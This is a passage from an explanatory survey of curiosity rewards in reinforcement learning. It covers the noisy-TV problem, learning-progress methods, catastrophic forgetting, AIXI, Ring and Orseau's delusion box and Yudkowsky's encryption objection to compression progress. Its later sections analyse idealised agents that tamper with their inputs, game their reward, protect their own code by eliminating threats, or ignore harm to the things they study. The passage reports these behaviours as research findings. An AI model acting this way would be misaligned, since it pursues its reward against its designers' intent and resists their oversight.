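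The researchers tested the agents in MiniGrid, a set of small simulated mazes. One otherwise useless action filled about half of the agent's next view with random values. This television badly reduced exploration by agents that used raw prediction error or random network distillation (RND), but hardly affected the AMAs. In Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders, an added action replaced the next frame with a random photograph, and the AMAs did better than all the alternatives.

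Burda and colleagues had not seen agents get stuck on noise in the Atari games, but Mavor-Parker and colleagues found a case in videos from an earlier curiosity experiment. In Bank Heist, the player drives a car through mazes and robs banks, which move to random places whenever the car goes from one maze to another. The curious agent kept driving in and out of mazes and dropping dynamite, though it couldn't predict when the dynamite would explode. Like the agent at the room boundary in Montezuma's Revenge, it had found a place where its own actions had unpredictable results. Subtracting the predicted variance from the same agent's reward stopped this behaviour.

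The MiniGrid results depended heavily on the settings. In an early version of the code, with λ and w both at 1, an agent found 85 new states without the television and only 5 with it. With λ at 0.1, it found 100 without the television and 92 with it. At that lower setting, the loss is lowest when the variance is ten times the average squared error, so the network tends to overestimate noise. For the two video games, the researchers kept λ at 1 but subtracted twice the variance. Both adjustments made the agent resist televisions by treating too much of its error as noise, which could also discourage it from exploring things it could learn.

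### Comparing the model with its previous version

Hou and colleagues returned to rewarding improvement with a method called Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM). At each step, the world model predicts the next observation, and the agent records the logarithm of the mean squared error. It keeps the latest errors in a fixed-length queue, together with the observation and action that preceded each one. Every N steps, the world model trains on the agent's stored experience, and a separate error model trains on the queue. Because the errors in the queue come from before the world model's latest update, the error model learns what error to expect from the previous version in a given situation. The reward is

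reward = expected log error of the previous model − log error of the current model

and it stays at zero until the queue is full. Apart from the logarithms, this closely resembles the reward from Schmidhuber's confidence module. Static can still produce a positive or negative reward on any one visit, but these should cancel over many visits.

Hou and colleagues prove a link with information gain, here the change in the agent's beliefs about the model's parameters:

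reward ≥ information gain / c

If the noise is Gaussian (bell-shaped), c is half the number of observations. The reward is zero whenever the information gain is zero, and the reverse holds if different errors always imply different probabilities for the data. The proof compares candidate models by their log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the data. Information gain is the average log-likelihood after learning, minus the logarithm of the average likelihood before learning. The reward replaces the average after learning with the log-likelihood of the best-fitting model, which can only increase the first term. It also replaces the logarithm of the average with the average of the logarithms, which can only reduce the second term. The difference between the terms is therefore at least as large as the information gain.

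This inequality guarantees some reward for learning but sets no upper limit, so an observation that earns more isn't necessarily more informative. The analysis also assumes Gaussian noise with the same spread everywhere, which isn't true of a maze with a television in one room. Hou and colleagues say it is difficult to analyse how well the theorems hold without this assumption, and they rely on experiments for such cases.

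They also prove that the expectation in the formula matters, because a reward that compares the new model with just one earlier model can be negative even when the agent has gained information. This can happen only if the new model isn't the exact best fit to the data, since no earlier model could fit better than that. In practice, networks rarely reach the exact best fit.

In one test, an image of a handwritten 0 always led to the same image again, while a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. LPM's rewards for both fell to zero after about 150 training steps. The AMA's rewards took about 400, and until then the AMA would have favoured the random digits. A second test measured how much of the possible range of positions and speeds a simulated car covered. In the noisy version, the agent could freeze the car and receive random observations instead.

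| Reward | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise |
|---|---|---|
| LPM | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement between several models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Prediction error on inverse-dynamics features | 90.9% | 12.8% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| AMA | 33.0% | 13.2% |

Noise reduced LPM's exploration the least, but without noise, two of the other methods explored more than LPM. With noise, LPM explored more than model disagreement did, but the difference was smaller than the variation between LPM's five runs.

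### Learning the noise floor

Bhaskara and Wang wanted to reward an agent for improving its model on everything it had seen so far, and not only on the latest observation. Computing that directly would mean retesting the model on its whole history after every update. But if the agent doesn't discount future rewards, most of the terms cancel. An observation from step 3 contributes the fall in its error from step 3 to step 4, then from step 4 to step 5, and so on. These add up to its error at step 3 minus its error at the end of training. The agent would therefore earn the same total from

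reward = current error − error that will remain at the end

The noise floor is the error that remains once the model is fully trained. It is zero for a fixed pattern, and for static it is the error of the best possible guess. This floor isn't known in advance, so a second network, the critic, estimates it. At each step, the agent records the error in the world model's prediction, then measures the error again after the model trains on the observation. The critic learns to predict this second error from the agent's situation, and the agent's reward is the first error minus the critic's estimate.

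Bhaskara and Wang call this method Curiosity-Critic. They argue that the critic can learn quickly because it only has to estimate how hard something is to predict. If it underestimates the noise somewhere, the reward there stays high and the agent keeps returning, which gives the critic more examples to learn from. Both of the simple 1991 formulas are special cases of this method. Raw error always sets the floor to zero, and one-step improvement sets it to the single error after the update.

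The test used the grid described earlier, with learnable patterns in the left half and random ones in the right half. The world model predicts a cell's pattern from its row and column. Neighbouring cells on the left show shifted versions of one pattern, so learning about one cell can help the model predict others. The agent moves at random 30% of the time and otherwise moves to the neighbouring cell with the highest average reward so far. Each method had five runs of 35,000 steps. The table leaves out the results for raw error and RND on the patterns, where both methods failed almost completely.

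| Reward | Final error on the learnable half | Share of late training spent there |
|---|---|---|
| None (random movement) | 2.35 | 42.6% |
| Visit count | 5.59 | 58.7% |
| One-step improvement | 2.94 | 32.2% |
| RND on the agent's position | 2.22 | 52.8% |
| Curiosity-Critic with a separate estimate for each cell | 1.91 | 32.0% |
| Curiosity-Critic with a neural network | 1.86 | 70.9% |
| Current error minus the true noise floor | 1.74 | 95.3% |

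The agent rewarded for one-step improvement spent 14.6% of early training and 32.2% of late training in the learnable half. That was far better than the result with raw error as the reward, but the final model was worse than the one from random movement. Bhaskara and Wang found that a single update could produce a large drop in error in either half. With the neural critic, the model's error fell below 3 after 13,400 steps, compared with 21,700 for RND on position and 34,400 for one-step improvement.

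The share of time in the learnable half doesn't fully explain the errors. The agent using the critic with a separate estimate for each cell spent no more time there than the agent using one-step improvement, but it learned a much better model. Bhaskara and Wang attribute the poor result for visit counts to time spent in the noisy half, but the randomly moving agent spent more time there and did better. The order of visits may also matter, because the model trains on one observation at a time.

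The grid may make the critic's task unusually easy. Each pixel is either on or off, so a model that predicts a value halfway between the two is wrong by the same amount every time, and the noise floor is a constant 7.07. The critic came within 5% of it by step 400. With more varied static, the error would fluctuate around the floor, which could become a problem because Bhaskara and Wang set negative rewards to zero. If a noisy place gave rewards of +1 and −1 equally often, they would cancel, but with the negative ones set to zero, the agent would receive an average of 0.5. They have not tested the method in larger environments such as Atari games.

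### Televisions that the agent switches itself

Another way to find what is learnable is ensemble disagreement, which trains several models on the same experience and rewards the agent where their predictions differ. The models start with different random weights, so they disagree about unfamiliar situations. With enough data about a random event, they should converge on predicting the average outcome, and the reward should disappear even though each model still gets individual outcomes wrong.

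In experiments by Mavor-Parker and colleagues, ensemble disagreement worked despite the television in MiniGrid but not despite the random photographs in the video games. It did even worse in Mario when random pixels replaced the photographs. The researchers suggest that the method fails when a source of noise contains too many new states. The models' predictions may agree for familiar states and still differ for each new picture.

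*CIG* adds a correction for repetition, in a method called Conditional Information Gain. The agent plans by imagining sequences of 15 steps, and an ensemble of five models predicts each step. Rewarding disagreement at every step separately would let the agent plan to visit the same uncertain corridor over and over. The new reward is roughly

reward = log(disagreement now + noise allowance − disagreement that earlier steps in the plan already account for)

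The noise allowance comes from the ensemble's typical prediction error. It makes small disagreements matter less, so the reward concentrates on large ones.

In the tests, agents could switch the televisions themselves. In two MiniGrid tasks, the "drop" action gave the floor random new colours, and in a third it changed the colour of an orb. In a maze for a four-legged robot, the walls changed colour whenever one of the agent's control signals passed a threshold. In a button puzzle, pressing the centre button changed the appearance of the robot arm. That button was also part of the puzzle, so the agent couldn't simply avoid it. None of the agents received any task reward.

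On the three noisy MiniGrid tasks, the success rates of RND, prediction error on inverse-dynamics features and three other methods fell to almost zero. Only Conditional Information Gain and Plan2Explore, an earlier method that rewards ensemble disagreement alone, kept solving the tasks, and Conditional Information Gain solved more of them. *CIG* describes both as immune to the television "by construction". But in the robot maze, the changing walls reduced the area Plan2Explore covered, while Conditional Information Gain kept nearly all of its coverage.

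The noise mattered less in the button puzzle, where even RND kept most of its coverage. The best method there combined Plan2Explore with a bonus for variety within an episode. It did better with the television than without it, and the researchers can't explain why. Resistance to noise doesn't guarantee the best exploration. On one MiniGrid task without a television, a method that rewards spreading out over many states had about twice as many successes as Conditional Information Gain.

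### Slow learners and hard lessons

A reward for improvement may lead an agent to give up on things it learns slowly. Suppose again that a pattern has an initial error of 8, but that each visit reduces the error by only 10%. The first visit now earns 0.8 instead of 4. The total over all visits is still 8, but an agent that discounts the future, or can make faster progress elsewhere, will leave early.

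Rewarding the current error minus the true noise floor would avoid this. The first visit would earn 8 in both cases, and the slow pattern would earn 80 in total, compared with 16 for the fast one. But Curiosity-Critic estimates the floor from the error just after an update. For the slow pattern, that error is 7.2 after the first visit, so a critic that predicts it accurately reduces the reward to 0.8. The grid experiments did not vary how fast the model learns, so this failure is predicted but has not been tested for this method.

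Colas, Fournier and colleagues (2018), in *CURIOUS*, took precautions against it. Their simulated robot arm chooses which skill to practise, such as pushing a cube or stacking one cube on another. It regularly tests itself and measures progress as the change in its success rate. With N skills, the probability of choosing skill i is

ε/N + (1 − ε) × |progress on i| / (sum of |progress| over all skills)

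The first term makes some choices random. Without it, the arm would neglect skills on which it is making no progress, either because they are too hard for now or because its progress has levelled off.

An agent may also mistake hard but learnable material for noise. Bhaskara and Wang note that their noise floor includes any error that a given model can't reduce, even if a better model could. They see this as an efficient use of a limited model, and it would help the agent in Savinov and Lillicrap's maze that kept tagging walls with a laser it couldn't learn to predict. But it could make an agent ignore something important. Mavor-Parker and colleagues give the example of a curious warehouse robot that is distracted by another robot whose goal it doesn't understand. The other robot's movements aren't random, and a better model might predict them.

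Mavor-Parker and colleagues also warn that variance estimates may be unreliable in unfamiliar territory. An agent that overestimates the noise there would avoid the places where it has the most to learn. In their tests, randomness in the agent's actions and limits on the reward seemed to offset such errors. Overestimating the noise could explain the AMA's coverage of only 33% in the noise-free car test, but other causes are possible.

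### Being paid again for forgotten lessons

When a network trains on new material, it can lose what it learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Hwang, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Neuro-Inspired Fragmentation and Recall to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Curiosity*, found this in agents with the RND bonus. In the Atari game Jamesbond, every episode opens with the same screen, so the bonus for that screen should shrink during training, but it rose. As the agent learned to survive longer, the predictor trained on more later scenes before it saw the opening screen again.

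The effect also appeared in a 10 by 10 grid where each cell had its own random list of numbers. The agent moved at random and could not step back onto its starting cell. When every episode lasted 200 steps, the bonus for the starting cell kept falling. The bonus rose when episodes gradually got longer, or when the agent never returned to the start.

An agent with a visit-count bonus can do much worse if it forgets even slightly. Hwang and colleagues tested this in a maze of rooms by multiplying the agent's counts by a fixed factor at every training iteration. Without forgetting, the agent earned an average task reward of 0.6 within 10 million steps. When the counts shrank by 0.1% per iteration, it earned almost nothing.

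These experiments show only that forgetting raises novelty bonuses. A reward for improvement has a similar weakness, because it measures the model only on what the agent is looking at now. Suppose a model reduces its error on pattern A from 8 to 0, then forgets A while training on pattern B. The agent loses no reward for forgetting A, because it isn't looking at A at the time. When it returns to A, it can earn another 8 for relearning it. If learning A also erases B, the agent can keep earning rewards indefinitely by alternating between them.

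Curiosity-Critic has the same gap, because a forgotten pattern has a high current error and, if the critic still rates it as learnable, a low noise floor. An agent that planned far enough ahead could seek out material that disrupts its own memory, much as an agent could spin the dial in the earlier example. None of these experiments shows an agent deliberately forgetting in order to earn more reward.

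The robot arm in *CURIOUS* is designed to return to skills that it is losing. It chooses what to practise next using the absolute value of its recent progress, so a falling success rate attracts practice as much as a rising one does. This is useful because the arm uses progress only to make that choice. If an agent instead planned to maximise its total absolute progress, getting worse at a skill would earn it as much reward as getting better.

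Retraining on old experience can prevent much of the forgetting. *Curious Replay for Model-based Adaptation* (2023) tested this with Plan2Explore by adding an object to the agent's world after 500,000 steps and removing it after 1.5 million. The model showed no sign of forgetting the object as long as the agent kept its large store of past experience. When the researchers cleared the store at the same time as they removed the object, the model's error rose sharply.

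### When there is nothing left to learn

A reward for learning should run out once the model has learned what it can. This is useful if the agent also has a task reward, because the task reward can then guide it. But if the agent hasn't yet found the goal, it has nothing left to guide it. The reward can come back if the agent reaches somewhere new. In Hou and colleagues' test on Montezuma's Revenge, LPM's reward gradually decayed, then jumped when the agent entered an unseen region after about 20 million steps. The agent began to score around then, while an agent using RND needed 50 million steps.

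An agent with no task reward may stop exploring. Mavor-Parker and colleagues trained five AMAs on Bank Heist without the game score. Some learned that the police don't chase a car that hasn't robbed a bank, so they could drive around the mazes for very long episodes. Four of the five explored well, but the researchers describe the fifth as "becoming bored and deciding to give up on exploration".

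## Ideal knowledge-seeking agents and a device that rewrites their senses

Some of the failures described so far came from weak learning. One agent kept tagging walls with a laser because its network couldn't predict the result, and others were rewarded again for things they had forgotten. A better learner would avoid these mistakes, but it might still watch noise or hide from stimulation if its reward favoured that. Theorists have studied this problem with idealised agents that have unlimited computing power and never forget. If such an agent still does something nobody wanted, the likely cause is its goal.

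### AIXI

The best-known agent of this kind is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about its environment. Each hypothesis is a program that takes the agent's actions as input and returns observations and rewards. Its starting weight is

weight = 2^(−length of the program in bits)

so one extra bit of length halves the weight. AIXI discards programs whose output doesn't match what it has observed. It then works out the expected reward of every possible plan, averaging over the remaining programs by weight, and takes the first action of the best plan.

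No computer can run AIXI. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) describes it and its relatives as models of rational behaviour rather than practical programs. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that a program can eventually get as close as one likes to the best choices of certain knowledge-seeking agents if they plan only a finite distance ahead, although nobody could tell when the program had run for long enough.

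### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, let agents modelled on AIXI choose what they observe by placing an imaginary device, the delusion box, between the world and the agent's senses. At every step the agent sends an ordinary action to the world and a program to the box. The box runs the program on the world's output and passes the result to the agent. The initial program leaves the output unchanged. An agent that uses the box to get more reward is tampering with its inputs, in the terms of Everitt and colleagues.

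Ring and Orseau compared four agents that differ only in what they value and when.

| Agent | Utility at each step | Steps that count |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward it observes, from 0 to 1 | The next m steps, equally |
| Goal-seeking | 1 when its observations meet the goal, which can happen once | All, with the weight halving at each step |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 if it predicted the observation correctly, otherwise 0 | The next m steps, equally |
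| Knowledge-seeking | Minus the prior probability of everything observed so far | Only the step m steps ahead |

The reward-seeking agent programs the box to show a reward of 1 forever. Let p be the probability it gives to the box's existence and r the average reward it expects without using the box. Using the box is worth at least p per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most p × r + (1 − p), which generously assumes a perfect reward in any world that has no box. The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, once

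p > 1 / (2 − r)

If the agent expects an average of 0.5 from honest work, it needs to be two-thirds sure that the box exists. If it expects 0.9, it needs to be about 91% sure.

The goal-seeking agent can be much less sure and still use the box. Its goal depends only on observations, so the box can show it the shortest sequence of observations that counts as success. If that sequence takes 3 steps and really achieving the goal takes 10, the agent uses the box once p exceeds 2^(3 − 10), which is less than 1%.

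The prediction-seeking agent makes the box output something simple, such as a constant signal, and predicts it perfectly, so it creates its own dark room instead of having to find one. Ring and Orseau's argument rests on the number of mistakes that an ideal predictor makes while learning, which is roughly −log₂ of the weight it initially gave to the truth. Suppose the program for the actual world has a weight of 2⁻⁵⁰⁰, while all the programs that contain a delusion box have a combined weight of 2⁻²⁰. The agent would make about 500 mistakes learning to predict the world but only about 20 learning that there is a box, so using the box saves it about 480 mistakes. These worlds are deterministic, so the agent would eventually have predicted everything correctly without the box. In a noisy world it would never stop making mistakes, so it would have a stronger reason to block out the world.

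A perfect predictor therefore has at least as much reason as a poor one to block out the real world. Ring and Orseau compare the agents with human drug users. The reward-seeking agent only needs to overwrite its reward and can still observe everything else, but the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations, so they can no longer see the real world.

The knowledge-seeking agent tries to make its history as improbable as possible, because few of its original hypotheses could have produced an improbable history. The box helps little with this, because the agent wrote the box's program and could have worked out the output itself. With the numbers above, playing with the box can reduce the weight of the surviving hypotheses to 2⁻²⁰, whereas studying the world can reduce it towards 2⁻⁵⁰⁰.

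Ring and Orseau argue for this conclusion but do not prove it as a theorem. Their statement about knowledge-seeking covers only an agent that already knows how its environment works, though they expect a learning agent to behave similarly. They claim only that the agent will not use the box consistently, so it might still test the box occasionally. An agent with limited computing power might also be unable to foresee what its own program would output. The encryption objection to compression rewards relies on the same weakness.

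In *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019) tested a similar device on reward-seeking agents that approximate AIXI in small grids. In different versions, stepping on a blue tile altered the agent's reward signal, its reward function, its observations or the process that produced them. Agents that planned only a short way ahead sometimes missed the opportunity, but they used the tile consistently when more computing power let them plan far enough ahead.

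One possible repair is to define the agent's utility over its model of the world instead of its raw observations. A cleaning robot then gains nothing by closing its eyes, since it still believes the dirt is there. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* defends this idea. The paper accepts that the repair requires an accurate model, but argues that an agent with a bad model will have simpler and more serious problems, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer. Majha and colleagues are less confident, because an agent that can edit its own memory might edit the model.

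### Staying intact

Ring and Orseau also consider an environment that can overwrite the agent's code. They compare each agent with a "survival agent", whose only goal is to keep its original code. In a simplified case, where the altered agent would do nothing and receive no reward, the ideal reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like the survival agent. The box already gives it the maximum reward for as long as its code stays intact, so it only has to protect that code.

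The prediction-seeking agent has a similar incentive, but it must also observe the world to avoid danger, and whatever it sees may cause prediction errors. The goal-seeking agent might look for a safe place before using the box. Ring and Orseau suggest that it could make itself safe by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, so an agent that wants to cut itself off from the world may first have to act on it extensively.

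The knowledge-seeking agent also has to survive to keep learning, and the threat of death makes it more cautious. But an intact agent that sits still learns nothing, so Ring and Orseau argue that the knowledge-seeking agent does more than try to survive.

### Paying for surprisal and paying for information

Orseau (2011) introduced the knowledge-seeking agent in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*. AIXI depends on someone to supply its rewards, and it can settle into poor behaviour because it stops exploring too early. Orseau's agent doesn't need anyone to supply rewards, since its only aim is to explore its world as well as possible. In one version, its utility is minus the probability of its history, as in Ring and Orseau's paper. In another, it is minus the logarithm of that probability, which is called surprisal.

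Surprisal is a good measure of knowledge as long as every hypothesis makes definite predictions. Suppose the agent gave an observation the probability p. The hypotheses that predicted something else drop out, and the weight of each survivor rises from w to w/p. Then

information gain = sum over survivors of (w/p) × log₂(1/p) = log₂(1/p)

because the new weights add up to 1. The agent earns exactly as much surprisal as information.

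Surprisal and information gain differ when a hypothesis can involve chance, because surprisal then includes noise as well as information. Aslanides and colleagues explain that an agent rewarded for surprisal will stay at a tile that shows random symbols if there are enough symbols to make each one less probable than anything the agent expects to find by exploring.

In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) changed the utility to information gain. They showed that the new agent does not treat noise as information. It also avoids actions that lead into inescapable traps, presumably because it would have little left to learn there.

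Aslanides and colleagues compared approximations of these agents in a 10 by 10 maze. One tile was a dispenser that paid out with a probability of 0.75 whenever the agent was on it. In one version, the agents knew everything except the dispenser's location, so they had nothing left to learn once they found it. The agents that preferred improbable observations then stayed at the dispenser, because whether it paid out was the only thing in the maze they couldn't predict. This gave them 0.81 bits of surprisal per step. The payout itself had no value to them, but an observer could easily have taken them for reward-seekers. The agent rewarded for information gain wandered at random, because every action was worth the same to it.

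In a second version, the agents also had to learn the layout of the maze and the payout rates. The information-gain agent explored considerably more than the others. In one run it found the dispenser early but ignored it, and by step 440 it had discovered more than 90% of the maze.

What counts as information depends on how the designer writes the hypotheses. Suppose an agent is about to watch 1,000 tosses of a fair coin. If its only hypothesis is that the coin is fair, the tosses contain no information. If it has a hypothesis for each of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible lists of results, each toss rules out half of those remaining and earns the agent 1 bit. The hypotheses also determine whether an agent can manufacture information by pulling the lever that spins the dial to a new digit. Each spin earns another 3 bits if the hypotheses describe the digits themselves, but nothing if they describe the mechanism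 and each already gives every digit a probability of 1/8.

### Why the reward runs out

An agent that earns information gain can expect only a limited total, however long it lives. Let H₀ be the entropy of its initial beliefs, meaning its uncertainty about which hypothesis is true, and let Hₜ be the entropy that it expects to remain after t steps. For an agent that updates its beliefs by the rules of probability, the expected information gain from a step is the expected fall in this entropy:

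expected gain at step t = Hₜ₋₁ − Hₜ

Adding up T steps gives

(H₀ − H₁) + (H₁ − H₂) + … + (H_T₋₁ − H_T) = H₀ − H_T

Every term between the first and the last cancels. For a list of separate hypotheses, entropy can't be negative, so

total expected information gain ≤ H₀

Discounting later gains can only make the total smaller.

If the hypotheses are the eight digits at which the dial may be stuck, all equally likely, H₀ is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. The agent earns all 3 bits if it looks at the dial once. If it can only ask yes-or-no questions that split the remaining digits in half, it earns 1 bit for each of three questions. If it asks whether the digit is in the upper half, and each answer has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, it earns an average of 0.53 bits from the first answer. It earns less on average each time it repeats the question, and the total for that question never exceeds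 1 bit. An agent rewarded for surprisal would receive 1 bit for the first answer and would still average 0.47 bits per answer after it knew the truth.

The limit applies to the gain the agent expects, averaged over its own beliefs, so it can gain more on a particular occasion. Suppose it gives one hypothesis a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the only alternative 999 in 1,000. H₀ is then about 0.011 bits, but if the unlikely hypothesis turns out to be true, the agent gains almost 10 bits. A looser limit covers such cases. The expected total gain in the true environment is at most H₀ divided by the weight the agent first gave to that environment, which is about 11.4 bits here. This follows because information gains are never negative and the true hypothesis contributes to the overall average in proportion to its weight.

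With infinitely many hypotheses, H₀ can be infinite, and the limit is then uninformative. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, avoid this by making the weights fall slightly faster with program length than AIXI's do. There is also no finite limit on what the agent can learn about a continuous quantity, such as the exact payout rate of a dispenser, because it could always learn another digit. But learning becomes very slow, since each further bit takes about three times as many new observations as the agent has already made.

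Cohen and colleagues use this limit in an agent called Inq, which seeks task reward but sometimes explores to learn. The more information it expects to gain, the more likely it is to explore. Because only a finite amount of information is available, the probability of exploring falls to zero, and the agent ends up acting almost as well as it could from its current situation. A pure knowledge-seeker has no task to return to, so it ends up like the agent that wandered at random in the maze.

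### When the hypotheses are wrong or the memory fails

These results assume that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. Cohen and colleagues call this "a very unassuming assumption" when the hypotheses include every computable environment. But AIXI is not computable itself, so it does not consider worlds that contain AIXI or another agent like it. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, use AIXI as their model of an agent that stands outside its environment. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, proved that an agent can perform almost optimally in the long run without an explicit model of its environment, but their proof still relies on this assumption, in the form of a "grain of truth" condition.

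Without that assumption, an agent rewarded for information gain can get stuck observing noise. Suppose it has only two hypotheses about a coin, that it comes up heads one time in four or three times in four, but the coin is fair. Each head triples the odds in favour of the second hypothesis, and each tail divides them by three. Heads and tails are equally common, so the odds keep returning to even. Whenever they are even, the agent expects to learn 0.19 bits from the next toss. If it has nothing better to study, it will keep tossing the coin and never find out that both hypotheses are wrong.

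The results also assume that the agent can't damage its own memory. The terms in the sum cancel only because the agent starts each step with the beliefs it had at the end of the last one. If it could erase what it knew about the dial, it could get the same 3 bits again. A designer could remove this gain by counting the erasure as a loss of 3 bits, but only if the record of what the agent used to know survives. Ring and Orseau let the environment overwrite the agent's code, but the history of actions and observations stays intact, so their argument doesn't cover this case.

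### Nothing but knowledge

Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence, since it alone behaves as its designers intended. Their result shows only that the agent won't deceive itself. It has no reason to care about anything except what it can learn, so it wouldn't value the survival of whatever it studies for its own sake. It would dissect an animal if it could learn more that way than by watching it. It might keep the animal alive for as long as it expected to learn more by doing so, but once it had learned everything it could, it would be indifferent to what happened to the animal.

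A theorem in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) suggests that adding a task reward doesn't remove the danger. It concerns agents that, like Inq, are certain to end up acting optimally in every computable environment. Such an agent has to keep trying everything, because it can never rule out that some neglected course of action has become the best one. The paper proves that, if the environment does not offer the agent close to the maximum reward forever, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become impossible for the agent to bring about.

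The theorem's name refers to the case in which the event is the agent's own destruction, but the event could equally be the destruction of the last member of a species. The guarantee of optimal behaviour does not prevent either, since it only requires the agent to do as well as it can from its present position. An agent that has destroyed itself still meets this requirement, because it earns zero whatever it does.

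Cohen and colleagues propose an alternative, Mentee, that leaves exploration to a mentor. When Mentee expects to gain a lot of information, it is more likely to let the mentor choose its actions, and this probability falls to zero as it learns. They prove that its performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's. In exchange, Mentee gives up the guarantee of finding the best possible behaviour, because it may never learn about anything the mentor wouldn't try.

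## Compression progress as an AI's goal and the objection from encryption

An ideal knowledge-seeking agent immediately sees every consequence of its beliefs, so only new observations can teach it anything. A limited agent can also learn by finding a pattern in observations it already has. *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) builds a general theory of curiosity on this fact. The theory extends the 1991 controllers' reward for improvement by rewarding an observer for every bit by which it learns to shorten the description of its whole history. At the Singularity Summit in 2009, Schmidhuber proposed compression progress as the best goal to give an AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, objected from the audience that such an AI would get more reward by encrypting worthless data and then revealing the key to itself.

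### Counting the saved bits

A compressor, in this theory, is a program that reproduces everything the agent has observed and done from a shorter description. The agent keeps the raw history and goes on looking for better compressors. When it finds one, it earns

reward = C(p_old, h) − C(p_new, h)

Here h is the history so far, p_old and p_new are the compressors before and after the improvement, and C is the cost in bits. The simplest cost is the length of the program, including any data stored in it. Schmidhuber also gives a version that charges for computing time:

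C = length of the program + log₂(running time)

A program that takes twice as long then costs one more bit.

A model that predicts the history better also compresses it more, because recording an event takes about as many bits as its surprisal under the model.

The agent has to test both compressors on the same history. This stops it from earning reward repeatedly by forgetting a pattern and relearning it, which simpler rewards for learning allow. If learning something new makes an old part of the history harder to compress, the extra bits count against the agent.

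An agent rewarded for compression progress soon stops getting reward from a dark room or from white noise. It quickly reaches a description of the room's unchanging view that it can't shorten any further, and it can't find a description of the noise shorter than the noise itself. Schmidhuber therefore rejects the usual measure of surprise, under which noise is maximally surprising, and counts only data with an undiscovered regularity as truly surprising.

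What counts as noise depends on the observer. The digits of π look random to a program that tries to predict each digit from the few before it, but a very short program can generate all of them. An agent that could consider only the first kind of program would get no more reward from the digits of π than from static.

### Gravity, songs and juggling

Schmidhuber calls something beautiful to an observer if the observer can describe it briefly, and interesting for as long as that description is getting shorter. Newton's law of gravity was a discovery in this sense because one short rule replaced many separate records of falling apples and other objects. Einstein's theory saved more bits by accounting for deviations from Newton's predictions.

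The same idea applies to choosing which song to hear next. A song the listener has just heard ten times has no patterns left to find, and one with a completely unfamiliar rhythm and tonality seems arbitrary. The best choice has a new pattern that the listener can pick up quickly. Jokes and works of art, on this account, combine familiar things so that the whole takes fewer bits to describe than the parts did separately. Scientists can state the regularity they have found, but someone looking at a painting may enjoy the progress without being able to describe it. Schmidhuber recalls learning to juggle three balls in front of a mirror and noticing that he grinned whenever he improved.

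These examples fit the theory but hardly test it. Schmidhuber calls the evidence about people anecdotal and proposes experiments in which people rate their enjoyment while learning to predict sequences. In *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, Looks (2010) doubts that people value all saved bits equally, since they care especially about faces and relationships. Looks also argues that people are too impatient to look at a complex painting in the order that would give them the most pleasure overall, so they prefer works that reveal their patterns at a controlled pace.

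### A device that manufactures discoveries

Yudkowsky recounted the summit exchange in a 2016 talk, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published as *AI Alignment*. He agreed that science helps an agent compress what it observes, but said the agent would get the most reward by building something that encrypts a stream of 1s and 0s and then reveals the key.

In a numerical version, the device encrypts a million 1s with a random 256-bit key and shows the agent the result. Without the key, the agent can't distinguish the stream from a million coin tosses, so it has to store all 1,000,000 bits. The device then prints the key, which brings the history to 1,000,256 bits. The agent can now replace the stream with the key and a short program, say 2,000 bits long, that writes a million 1s and encrypts them. Its reward is

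1,000,256 − 2,256 = 998,000 bits

The device then chooses a new key and starts again. The agent already has the program, so in the next round it adds only the new key to its description, and its reward rises to about 1,000,000 bits.

An agent can only save bits that it first had to store, so its total reward can't exceed the number of bits it has observed minus the length of its final description. The maximum is therefore 1 bit of reward per bit observed, and the device yields about 99.97% of that from the second round on. Data from a telescope or a laboratory would normally yield much less, because some of it is noise and the agent can already predict some of the rest.

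Here the agent manufactures unpredictability, as it did with the lever that spins a dial to a new digit. Each spin gave it 3 bits of information and 3 bits of reward, while each round with the device gives it 256 bits of information and about a million bits of reward.

Yudkowsky used the example to argue more generally that people who propose a goal for an AI think of good behaviour that would score well, such as science and art, but a capable AI searches through options they would never consider. An agent that could not yet build such a device might do science instead, so its designers could learn little from its early behaviour about what it would do later.

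### Knowing the pattern but not the key

One might reply that an agent that built the device already knows the stream is a million encrypted 1s. This reply works if the agent has unlimited computing power. The key is the only thing such an agent doesn't know, so the bound on information gain limits what it can expect to learn to 256 bits. After seeing roughly the first 256 bits of the stream, it could rule out the wrong keys and predict the rest.

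Compression progress, however, depends on the compressor the agent has. An agent can know that a short description exists without having it, just as a mathematician can prove that a large number has factors without being able to find them. A limited agent could know exactly how its device works and still need a million bits to store the output.

The agent must not know the key. If it had chosen the key, the key would be in its stored history, and its compressor could use it from the first bit of the stream. So the agent would have the device generate a random key and hide it until the end. Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent had little use for the delusion box because it could work out what its own program would show it, which a hidden key would prevent.

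A rule forbidding the agent from hiding information from itself would have to distinguish the device from an ordinary experiment, which also produces data that the agent can't interpret until later.

### Does computing time count?

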